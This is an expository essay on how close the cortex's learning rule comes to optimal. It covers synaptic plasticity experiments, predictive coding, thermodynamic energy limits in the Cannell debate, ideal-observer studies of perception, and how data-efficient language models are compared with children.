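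Jang and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested the rule on slices of mouse brain. They stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron at 25 or 50 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, then at either rate for another tenth. At the same time, they injected a weaker or stronger current into the receiving neuron, so that activity on both sides of the synapse rose, fell or stayed steady together. After ten repetitions, they measured the strength of the connection for up to 45 minutes.

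| Stimulation | Neurons tested | Strength after 30–35 minutes (1.00 = no change) |
|---|---|---|
| Rising, 25 to 50 Hz | 12 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| Falling, 50 to 25 Hz | 18 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| Steady, 25 Hz | 12 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| Steady, 50 Hz | 11 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

The rising and falling patterns contained the same total stimulation but had opposite effects, which a rule based on total activity cannot explain. This is the clearest result, because the two averages differ by almost four standard errors (the ± figures are standard errors). The average was also higher for the rising pattern than for steady 50 Hz stimulation, where standard Hebbian rules predict the most strengthening. That result is less secure, because by my calculation the gap is just under two standard errors. A larger experiment could settle the second comparison fairly easily.

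The slices also came from the hippocampus, and the neocortex may follow a different rule. The test concerned single synapses under artificial stimulation. It did not show that the pulvinar produces separate prediction and outcome phases in a living animal, or that the resulting synaptic changes reduce errors across a whole network.

The hippocampus has at least one other way of learning. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a recently discovered form of plasticity that works over several seconds and may let an animal learn from one event. O'Reilly notes that a similar mechanism has been found in layer 5 of the neocortex, and treats it as a specialised addition to the slower learning elsewhere. If that is right, a single column of cortex contains two learning rules. Mountcastle could still be correct that every area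 has the same combination, but "the cortex's learning algorithm" would then mean a set of rules that work together.

### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

In predictive coding, the cortex also learns by comparing predictions with outcomes, but separate neurons represent the errors. Each area sends the area below a prediction of its activity. Error neurons in the lower area subtract the prediction from the actual activity and send the difference back up. The higher area adjusts its activity to reduce the difference, and synapses change in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the activity of the sending neuron. All of these signals are available locally, and in 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that this procedure approximates backpropagation under certain conditions.

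O'Reilly objects that this arrangement needs separate pathways for predictions and errors, which seem unlikely in such densely connected tissue. He also notes that in the standard version only errors travel up the hierarchy, but neurons in higher areas respond to what is actually present. His first objection is weaker than he suggests. Besides the separate populations for forward and feedback signals, Granier and colleagues cite evidence that neurons in layers 2 and 3 respond differently to prediction errors, and that one type of inhibitory neuron in the mouse parietal cortex carries a strong error-correcting signal. They conclude that it is still unclear whether cortical circuits compute errors explicitly, as in predictive coding, or implicitly, as O'Reilly proposes.

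In both theories, the brain's rule is valuable because it comes close to backpropagation. Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that the brain might do something better than backpropagation, which they call prospective configuration. The network first settles into the activity pattern it should have after learning, and its connections then change to make that pattern easier to produce next time. Networks that use predictive coding naturally behave this way.

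A toy example shows the advantage. A child who hears the front door expects a parent's voice and the dog's bark. One neuron, active at level 1, drives both expectations through connections of strength 1, so each expectation is also at level 1. One evening the parent speaks but the dog is away. Backpropagation weakens the connection leading into the shared neuron because it contributed to the mistaken expectation of a bark, but this also weakens the correct expectation of a voice. A single learning step large enough to halve the expectation of a bark lowers the expectation of a voice from 1 to 0.71.

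In a simple predictive-coding network, the shared neuron first settles at two-thirds, a compromise between its input and the two outcomes. The connections then change to support that pattern. The connection to the voice grows stronger to make up for the shared neuron's lower activity. A step that halves the expected bark now leaves the expected voice at 0.875, so the child forgets less of what was right.

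Song and colleagues report simulations in which this kind of learning beats backpropagation in situations that animals often face, such as learning from one experience at a time. Simulations cannot show that the cortex learns this way, but if it does, an engineer who replaced its rule with plain backpropagation might make it worse. However, the network takes time to settle, and the advantage matters less on a computer that can process large batches of examples.

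### Similar representations from different learning rules

Researchers have also tried to identify the brain's learning rule by comparing its responses with those of artificial networks. A common method, representational similarity analysis, compares which images produce similar responses in each system. Suppose the responses of a patch of cortex differ by 0.2 between images A and B, 0.7 between B and C, and 0.8 between A and C. A network that ranks the three pairs in the same order gets a perfect score. A light meter that reads 10, 12 and 30 for the three images also gets one, even though it has learned nothing, because its differences of 2, 18 and 20 are in the same order.

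A small study by Leutenegger, an independent researcher, compared networks trained by four different rules, and an untrained network with random connections, with brain scans of three people viewing 720 images. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the primary visual cortex, the untrained network scored 0.053, the network trained by backpropagation scored 0.022, and a single number for each image's brightness scored 0.054.

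Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traced the untrained network's advantage to a choice in preparing the data. Some points in a brain scan respond more strongly than others to every image. If researchers leave this shared pattern in the data, the comparison depends largely on how strongly each image excites the area overall, which in the primary visual cortex follows the image's contrast. Removing the pattern cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. With a different method, which fits a model to predict the response at each point from the network's features, the trained network did better in the original data and in all eight people in a second dataset. A simple measure of brightness and contrast still did better than any of the networks.

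*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) originally reported that predictive coding, one of the more brain-like learning rules, preserved a network's similarity to visual cortex better than backpropagation did. A software fault had produced this result, and after the correction predictive coding did slightly worse than backpropagation. The corrected result is still a poor guide to predictive coding in general, because the version tested barely changed the network's first layer and never changed its third.

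These reversals weaken arguments from similar representations, including Cannell's argument that deep learning and the brain have arrived at the same kind of algorithm. Even an untrained network can score high because of contrast or its architecture. Training did help in an area that responds to objects. There, the networks trained by backpropagation, predictive coding and a rule based on the timing of pulses all beat the untrained one, but the study could not distinguish the trained networks' scores from one another. All the scores in that area were below 0.01, so the study might have missed real differences.

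Learning produces structure in a network that architecture alone does not. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 trained models with untrained ones. The untrained models shared a good deal of structure, but it differed strongly from the structure that the trained models shared. Similarity to a trained network can therefore be evidence that a cortical area has learned from images, though it is poor evidence about which learning rule the area used.

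Experiments on synapses can distinguish between the rules more directly, since the rules predict different changes from the same stimulation. Repeating the test by Jang and colleagues on slices of visual, motor and frontal cortex would be a good start. If rising activity strengthened synapses and steady activity left them unchanged in all three areas, this would support a shared rule much more strongly than anatomy can. If the areas differed in the direction of the change as well as its size, it would be much less plausible that they use one algorithm with different settings.

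## How close the brain comes to physical and perceptual limits

Neuroscientists can't yet say how close the cortex's learning rule is to optimal, because they don't agree on what the rule is. For several other properties of brains, researchers can calculate a limit set by physics or statistics and compare real brains with it. Cannell thinks these comparisons bear on learning too. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, which announced a contest for critics of the essay, Cannell reasons that the process that optimised the brain's hardware also optimised its learning algorithms over the same period.

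### Landauer's bound

Computers give off heat partly because they discard information. A machine that adds 3 and 4, keeps the 7 and discards the inputs cannot work backwards, because the 7 might have come from 2 and 5. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release heat of at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. Before the erasure, a memory cell could hold either a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it has only one possible state. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings together to fall, so the surroundings must gain some, which means taking up heat. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is 2.97 × 10^−21 joules, as *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) calculates.

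If the brain uses 10 watts for 10^14 synaptic events a second (an event is one pulse arriving at one synapse), each event uses 10^−13 joules, about 34 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Yudkowsky estimated the ratio at about half a million in a 2021 passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He attributed the excess to the thousands of ions that a neuron must pump across each stretch of its membrane before it can fire again.

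### Cannell's minimum for a synapse

Cannell accepts Landauer's principle but thinks a synapse does far more than erase one bit. *Brain Efficiency* first argues that a conventional switch using only Landauer's minimum energy gets the bit wrong about half the time. Using 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10^−20 joules) cuts the error rate to about 1 per cent. Highly reliable switches need about 1 electronvolt, or 54 times the minimum.

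A synapse also has to multiply the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. It does this in analogue form, using the size of a current to represent a number. A current consists of separate charged particles, and chance affects how many get across. Suppose each particle has a 50% chance of crossing. With 1,000 particles, the number that cross typically varies by about 16.
If that range were divided into 256 levels (8 bits of precision), the levels would be only about four particles apart, so they would blur together. With 100,000 particles, the levels would be about 390 particles apart and the variation would be only about 160.

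Cannell therefore estimates that an 8-bit multiplication needs about 100,000 charge carriers. At 0.1 electronvolts per carrier, each multiplication uses 1.6 × 10^−15 joules, so 10^14 multiplications a second use 0.16 watts. By this estimate, the brain's 10 watts is about 60 times the minimum, not 34 million times.

Wiring accounts for most of the remaining gap. Cannell models a nerve fibre as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and moving a bit across each tile takes energy. At 10^−19 joules per tile, a million kilometres of fibre carrying 10 bits a second would use 1 watt, which is Cannell's estimate for reliable signalling in the brain.

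The result depends heavily on the assumed precision, because each extra bit roughly quadruples the number of carriers. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse in the hippocampus at about 5 bits. If every synapse worked at that precision, the minimum energy for multiplication would be 64 times lower, and the brain would use about 4,000 times that minimum. Cannell defends the estimate by arguing that synapses vary widely in precision and that the most precise ones account for most of the energy.

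### The answers to Cannell

Yudkowsky found the conclusion impossible to believe. He pointed out in the contest thread that each signal across a synapse takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, that thousands of ions then flow through the membrane, and that the cells later have to pump all of these back. He could not see how a system with so many irreversible steps per signal could be within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores and updates the connection's strength, and that a digital circuit doing the same jobs would need at least 10,000 to 100,000 transistors. Yudkowsky replied that this did not explain why the job needs so many molecules.

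Another participant questioned whether the operations needed to model a synapse measure the useful computing it does. Simulating the particles in a container of gas might take 10^15 operations a second, but the gas is not doing that much useful computing. An 8-bit multiplication might likewise be a good model of a synapse even if thinking requires much less. Cannell replied that engineers count a chip's operations in the same way, even when its program wastes most of them. That is a fair defence of the count as a measure of hardware, but it leaves open whether the brain uses its operations well.

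DaemonicSigil, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes the physics. A machine may need 1 electronvolt to hold a bit reliably, but in principle it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. It also doesn't have to multiply with a noisy current. A digital multiplier that erases its two 8-bit inputs needs about 0.3 electronvolts to erase those 16 bits, instead of thousands. By that standard, the brain uses about two million times the minimum energy. Moving a bit also has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

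Cannell replied that these savings require exotic technology, such as reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and can recover the energy they use. Nobody has built a practical large-scale reversible computer. According to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, Charles Bennett began studying reversible algorithms in 1973, and later researchers worked out how much time and memory they need. Cannell said the claim had applied only to conventional computers, and agreed to say so more carefully.

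Cannell also objected that DaemonicSigil, in the follow-up *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, confuses the average energy used over many erasures with the energy needed to reliably erase one particular bit. I think DaemonicSigil has the stronger argument here. A power budget is an average over a vast number of erasures, and in standard physics a slow enough erasure can use little energy on average and still have a tiny error rate.

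The wiring estimate fared worst. A contestant called spxtr calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable can carry 160 billion bits a second while losing 0.9 watts as heat. That is about 0.06 femtojoules (10^−15 joules) per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's lower bound of about 10. Byrnes added that the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises almost everywhere at once, so the wire does not copy a bit from tile to tile. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk on Cannell's perspective, wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the tile model "seems likely invalid". Cannell's figure could still be reasonable for an axon, which is thin and leaky and has to boost the pulse repeatedly along its length, but it would then reflect the limits of living tissue rather than a law of physics.

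### What counts as one operation

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated in 1989 that sending a pulse along about a millimetre of axon takes 5 × 10^−15 joules. Cannell divides this energy among a million tiles, each a nanometre long, and gets about twice Landauer's minimum per tile. If the whole pulse counts as delivering one bit, its energy is 1.7 million times the minimum.

Other estimates depend just as much on the unit chosen. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) assumes that each synapse does as much computation as one compartment in a detailed computer simulation of a neuron, and estimates that the brain uses 16.6 times the minimum energy. Its bound of 1.3 × 10^−21 joules is less than half the value for body temperature. Correcting this lowers the ratio to about 7. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) instead uses bits of information. Sending a bit through a chemical synapse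 takes about 10^5 *kT*, and storing a bit by changing a synapse takes about 5 × 10^6 *kT*.

Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, give the estimate most favorable to the brain. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged on a sphere and estimated that the whole brain can perform 6.24 × 10^18 high-precision operations a second. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that each operation erases 128 bits, which would require a minimum of 2.37 watts, and allots 3 watts to computing and communication. But nobody has observed a brain performing that many precise operations. If the brain used those 3 watts for only 10^14 one-bit events a second, it would be using about 10 million times the minimum power instead of 1.26 times.

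| What counts as the work | Energy used, as a multiple of the minimum for that work |
|---|---|
| One erased bit per synaptic event | 34 million |
| One bit stored in a synapse (*Information thermodynamics*) | 7 million |
| Two erased 8-bit numbers per synaptic event (DaemonicSigil's standard) | 2 million |
| One bit sent through a synapse (*Information thermodynamics*) | 140,000 |
| One 8-bit analogue multiplication per synaptic event (Cannell's standard, without wiring) | 60 |
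| One simulated compartment per synapse (*Energetics of the brain and AI*, corrected) | 7 |
| 6.24 × 10^18 high-precision operations a second (Ma and Guo) | 1.26 |

The most direct evidence comes from blowflies, in which Simon Laughlin and colleagues measured the energy cost of visual information. *Brain activity and cognition* reports the result as 5 × 10^−14 joules per bit, or 10,000 molecules of ATP. These figures disagree, since 10,000 molecules supply only about 10^−15 joules, but even the lower one is more than 300,000 times Landauer's minimum. Neurons are therefore far from the physical limit on handling information, though they may be close to what cells can achieve.

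### Communication and computation in the cortex

Cells might reasonably use far more energy for computing than Landauer's minimum if sending the results takes even more. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) estimates that computation uses 0.2 watts and long-distance communication more than 20 times as much. Computation here means combining a neuron's inputs, and communication mainly means sending pulses to distant cells. A later version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives figures of 0.1 and 3.5 watts, and the title of the paper published in 2021 includes the resulting ratio of 35. Computer chips have a similar imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

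Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation yields 10^8 times fewer bits per joule than the best possible. They still call this energy use optimal, given how much energy communication takes. Suppose a neuron uses 35 units of energy to send a pulse, and either 1 unit to compute a one-bit message or 3 units to compute a two-bit message. Counting computation alone, the one-bit message takes less energy per bit, 1 unit instead of 1.5. With communication included, it takes 36 units per bit, while the two-bit message takes 19.

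Levy and Calvert make two predictions of how many synaptic transmissions it takes to make a neuron fire, 2,500 and 2,000. These are fairly close, which is encouraging for the idea that selection has tuned neurons for bits per joule. Some synapses also seem to give up information to save energy. *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* describes neurons that do this by responding less strongly to their inputs.

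### Wiring length

If communication uses more of a nervous system's resources than anything else, animals should benefit from keeping connections short. Christopher Cherniak tested this in the worm *C. elegans*, whose neurons mostly sit in 11 clusters called ganglia. In 1994 he reported that, of the 39,916,800 ways to arrange 11 clusters in a row, the worm's actual order needs the least wire.

Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag reached a different conclusion in *Nonoptimal component placement, but short processing paths* (2006). They used a computer to rearrange individual neurons and found a layout that would reduce the worm's wiring by 48 per cent. Rearranging 95 areas of the macaque cortex would reduce the wiring between them by 32 per cent. The two results for the worm are compatible, because a layout can be the best arrangement of whole ganglia and still be far from the best arrangement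 of individual neurons.

The extra wire reduces the number of steps a signal must take. Kaiser and Hilgetag also built networks that used only the shortest possible connections, and signals had to pass through more intermediate cells or areas. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, a long fibre that replaces five short steps with one saves 40 milliseconds, minus the extra travel time.

Pallasdies and colleagues describe similar compromises within single neurons. Neurons involved in fast tasks seem to be built more for short delays than for saving wire. Models of a part of the brainstem that compares when sounds reach the two ears suggest that its cells save energy only where this does not impair their timing. Like the sharp sight of vertebrates, this is good evidence that selection can fine-tune an inherited design.

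### The ideal observer

Perception researchers use a different limit, the ideal observer, which is the best possible performance on a task given the available information. That information can be everything in the light or sound, or only what remains after noise in the person's senses. The second standard is easier to meet because it allows for sensory limits such as poor eyesight and tests only how well the brain uses the information it receives.

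Marc Ernst and Martin Banks applied the second standard in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002). People used sight, touch, or both to judge which of two ridges was taller. They saw each ridge as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it through devices that pushed back against the thumb and forefinger. The experimenters could therefore make a ridge look one height and feel another.

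Ernst and Banks first measured the smallest difference in height that people could reliably detect with each sense alone. For a standard ridge 55 millimetres high, the threshold for touch was about 8.5 per cent of that height. The threshold for vision rose from about 4 per cent to about 20 per cent as the experimenters scattered the dots more widely in depth.

The ideal observer takes a weighted average of the two senses. If σ_V and σ_T are the thresholds for vision and touch, the weight on vision should be

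*w* = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²).

An ideal observer would give sight about 82 per cent of the weight when vision is clear and about 15 per cent when it is noisiest. To measure the weights people used, Ernst and Banks made the seen and felt heights of a ridge differ by up to 6 millimetres. If the ridge looks 58 millimetres high and feels 52, the ideal observer judges it to be about 57 with clear vision and about 53 with the noisiest. As vision got noisier, people's judgements shifted from sight towards touch in close to the predicted proportions.

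People seem to have combined sight and touch, rather than relying on sight in some trials and touch in others. Such switching could also explain the shift, but it would not make their judgements more precise, as averaging two noisy measurements does. When both senses are equally reliable, the ideal observer's threshold using both is 29 per cent lower than with either alone. People's thresholds with both senses were also close to the ideal.

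### Where perception falls short

Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison collected the evidence against optimality in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (2018). They describe eight kinds of suboptimal decision, including poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy, misplaced confidence, and wrong weights for sensory cues in tasks like Ernst and Banks's.

People also give too little weight to how often things occur. If a faint target appears in three-quarters of trials, someone who ignores this is right 69 per cent of the time. The ideal observer demands less evidence before reporting a target, and is right 78 per cent of the time. People usually adjust in the right direction but not far enough. Someone who adjusts half as far as the ideal observer is right 76 per cent of the time. Adjusting too little is clearly suboptimal, but here it lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points,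 so there is little to gain from correcting it.

Some illusions seem to contradict sensible inference. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. Larger things usually weigh more, so an observer who relied on that expectation should judge the larger one heavier.

Rahnev and Denison suggest that suboptimal decisions can arise from wrong assumptions about the senses, wrong expectations about the world, wrong penalties for errors, or a poor rule for choosing. They also object that a researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by adjusting the assumed expectations and penalties afterwards. They would prefer researchers to build models that predict behaviour across many tasks instead of asking whether it is optimal.

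In a reply, *Credo for optimality*, Alan Stocker argued that the assumption of optimality had produced many of the field's best models, and that researchers should refine it by adding the brain's limitations. He and Xue-Xin Wei had done this for some biases in 2015, showing that an ideal observer whose neurons represent common values more finely than rare ones can make errors that point away from the common values. Christopher Summerfield and Vickie Li likewise suggested, in *Perceptual suboptimality: Bug or feature?*, that distortions can help a biological system code and compute efficiently.

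In their response to the commentaries, Rahnev and Denison concluded that much of the disagreement was about the word "optimal". They accepted that behaviour is "sensible" but denied that optimality alone can predict all of it. Stocker's approach helps explain behaviour, but each limitation a researcher adds to the ideal observer weakens the claim that behaviour is optimal.

### From good performance to good learning

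Ernst and Banks tested adults, who had decades of practice at looking at and handling objects. In 2008 Monica Gori and colleagues reported that children under about eight do not combine sight and touch in this way. One sense dominates their judgements, even when it is the less reliable one, and their performance becomes close to ideal only between eight and ten. Children may learn to weight their senses through years of practice, though the brain's physical maturation could also explain part of the change. Adult performance alone can't show whether a better learning algorithm would have needed only weeks.

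The quality of the senses is even weaker evidence that the brain's learning is near-optimal. As Pallasdies and colleagues point out, an animal can never recover information its sense organs fail to capture, so the first stages of vision are under strong pressure to capture as much as possible. That pressure could produce excellent eyes in an animal that still learns slowly from what it sees.

Errors do not show that the learning algorithm is bad, either. A person may stop improving because the remaining gain is so small, as with the faint target.

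Energy measurements mostly concern signalling. According to *Information thermodynamics*, the slow chemistry that changes synapses uses only about 4 to 11 per cent as much energy as synaptic transmission at low firing rates. A learning rule that needed twice as much of this chemistry would therefore barely change the brain's energy budget, whether it learned twice as fast or half as fast. Cannell is right that selection worked on hardware and learning over the same period, but one may have been easier to improve than the other. In the discussion of DaemonicSigil's essay, Cannell calls the argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

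A more relevant standard would be an ideal learner, which makes the best possible use of each new experience. In the task with the faint target, if an ideal learner were told the right answer after each trial, it would know the base rate to within about 4 percentage points (one standard error) after 100 trials. A person who needed 1,000 trials to know it equally well would be using only a tenth of the available information. But someone who expects the base rate to change is right to discount old trials, so to judge how well a person learns, the experimenter would also have to know how much change that person had learned to expect.

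## Whether engineered systems already learn better than the cortex

Nobody can yet calculate what an ideal learner could learn from a child's experience, but we can make a rougher comparison between the cortex and AI systems. The comparison depends on both what a system can do after training and how much experience it needed to get there. If one student scores 90 on a French test after 100 hours of study and another scores 95 after 10,000 hours, the second speaks better French but is probably the worse learner. We therefore cannot tell from scores alone whether a machine's learning algorithm is better than the cortex's.

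### What AI systems can do

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. In October OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, which fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 6 per cent of those posed, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing time on average.

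Machines are less dominant in paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.2 reached that standard in 41.3 per cent of projects. The best agent in October 2025 had reached it in 2.5 per cent.

AI models still make odd mistakes in visual perception. Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they also had to be right on repeated tries and close variants, and visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Because the exam is based on questions that models had got wrong, it does not measure how common such errors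 are in ordinary use.

These results are compatible with Cannell's claim about the cortex, which covers only tasks that mattered to animals and so excludes proving theorems. Cannell's main example of an evolutionarily old task is vision, where the best models still make mistakes.

### A lifetime of words

Data efficiency is easiest to compare in language, because researchers can count words. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million by age 13. Someone who heard 7 million words a year for 80 years, and read for an hour a day at 240 words a minute for 70 of those years, would take in about 930 million words.

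Wilcox and colleagues (2025) note that many language models train on trillions of words. One trillion is over 10,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard and about 1,000 times the reader's lifetime total. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need 143,000 years to hear that many. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the usual gap between models and children at three or four orders of magnitude.

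But a model may need less text than its training set contains. Engineers have used so much because text was cheap and adding more kept improving the models. Measuring the gap between models and children requires training models on as much language as a child receives and testing how well they learn.

### Training on a child's ration

In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes the aim as keeping the number of words close to what a person might encounter in the first 13 years of life.

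One of its main tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The score is the share of pairs in which a model gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model in the review, GPT-BERT, scores 0.81 after 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. People score about 0.9 individually and 0.96 when researchers pool their answers.

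Children do better with less data. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process syntax much as adults do. That total may be too high, since at 2 to 7 million words a year, a five-year-old would have heard only 10 to 35 million.

The models do much worse on rarer constructions. A small model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on a test of grammar that linguists have long thought children could not learn from speech alone. Even with 50 million words, it barely beat chance on forming questions.

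Progress has also been uneven. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new model in the 100-million-word track beat versions of the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT. The best new model averaged 39.0 across the tests, against 43.5 for GPT-BERT. In the 10-million-word track, a new model averaged 42.3, beating the best version of GPT-BERT, which averaged 37.4. These averages partly reward resembling people, for instance in which words are hard to predict, so they do not measure skill alone.

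Some of the models trained on 100 million words matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on the paired sentences, although models like Llama train on far more text. They fell short of both Llama and people on tests of language understanding. Learning common grammar therefore seems to take little data, and models probably use most of the extra text to learn rarer constructions, meanings and facts about the world.

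The models may also learn differently from children. Bazin and colleagues found that small models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on grammar as models trained on Wikipedia. Presenting simple sentences before complex ones has not helped consistently either. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that the most consistent gains in the first round came from changes to the model's architecture, training objective and settings, and to how the text was prepared. Earlier rounds used only English, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track that adds Dutch and Chinese.

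### How many times may a learner use the same sentence?

BabyLM models train on the same text several times. Ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words of training, and Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence only once. The organisers originally set no limit on passes, arguing that people can go back to their memories. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores that year rose strongly with the amount of computation. In 2025 the organisers capped training at ten passes, and the link between computation and scores largely disappeared in the text-only tracks.

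Revisiting experience may be necessary for learning words from sound. Alexander Antipov (2026), writing for the Russian site SecurityLab, described a network that learned no words until it could return to earlier input. Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026), writing in the Russian science magazine N + 1 about what may be the same work, reported that a network trained on recordings from a thousand days of infants' surroundings gained vocabulary at the same rate as children. A thousand days are usually estimated to contain 5 to 19 million words.

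Brains also replay experience. While a rat sleeps, cells in its hippocampus fire in the same order as they did on a recent run. Nobody knows how often a child's brain replays a typical sentence, so ten passes could be too many or too few for a fair comparison.

### Buying data efficiency with computation

Engineers have recently begun to study how well a model can learn from limited text when computing power is plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their models to 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 150 million words of English. With ordinary training, predictions on new text got worse if the network was too large or went through the data too many times, because it memorised its examples.

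Kim and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training. The first was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every connection a little at each step so that only connections the data keep supporting stay large. For the largest networks, the best setting was 30 times the usual one. The second change was to train several networks separately and average their predictions. They estimate that with unlimited computing power, ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well.

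Their results also bear on whether people learn from little data simply because their brains are so large. With strong weight decay, the average prediction loss followed

*L* = 0.05 / *N*^1.02 + 3.43,

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters the first term is about 0.035, so even an infinitely large network would improve by only that much. Averaging many 300-million-parameter networks brought the estimated limit down to 3.27. If brains followed the same law, their 100 trillion synapses would explain very little of their data efficiency. A different learning rule might make better use of size.

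Other methods also reduce the amount of data a model needs. The research group Q Labs averaged ten networks trained on 100 million tokens and matched a standard model trained on a billion, according to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). They reached this tenfold gain in a few weeks. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues also trained their models on copies of the text with random words hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times the data. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) reports a network that carries its computation at one position in the text over to the next. Ordinary models of the same size needed 1.38 times as many tokens to match it.

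If these three gains multiplied, they would total about 18-fold and shrink a 10,000-fold gap to about 550-fold. But they probably overlap, since averaging and hiding words both discourage memorising. The returns also diminish. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes over a text are nearly as good as fresh data, but further passes soon add little. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis found a similar saturation in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) when they expanded a fixed set of text by repeating or paraphrasing it.

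Models with childlike knowledge may still need far more data than a child does. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered web text down to the American elementary-school curriculum and trained models on the remaining 88 billion tokens. That is about 66 billion words, over 800 times the most that an 11-year-old is likely to have heard. But they were studying what models can do beyond their training material, and did not try to find the least data that would be enough.

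### Cannell's comparisons, four years on

Cannell estimated in 2022 that a language model needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person. For a person who has heard or read 100 million words, that comes to between 100 billion and a trillion. Today's training sets are at or above the top of that range, and models now outdo most people at many written tasks, so the estimate has held up reasonably well. Since then, new evidence has shown that better training can reduce the number of words a model needs at least tenfold.

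*Brain Efficiency* also compares brains with programs that play Go. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game from only the rules and play against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it could beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A professional who plays ten games a day for 30 years plays about 110,000, or about 1/45 as many, but also learns from teachers and from centuries of recorded games.

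The gap had closed in some simpler games by 2021. Weirui Ye and colleagues reported that their program EfficientZero, after two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, had a median score slightly above that of human testers who had practised for about as long. It got more out of those two hours by learning to predict the game and using its predictions to plan ahead.

The human testers knew a great deal before they started playing. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps by altering a simple video game so that its objects no longer looked or behaved as players expected, while the underlying problem stayed the same. Players needed about two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the altered one. So part of what looks like fast learning is knowledge that people already have, from evolution or from earlier in life.

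### Senses and bodies

Counting only words leaves out most of what a child takes in. Cannell's figure of 10^15 bits of compressed experience covers about 30 years, so a 13-year-old would have received about 4 × 10^14 bits. If a word carries about 10 bits, a trillion words carry 10^13 bits, so by this count the child has had about 40 times as much data as the language model.

But most of those bits have little to do with grammar. Children born blind miss the largest part of the sensory stream and still learn to speak fluently, so sight cannot explain most of a child's advantage with language. Touch, hearing and other people's reactions could explain some of it.

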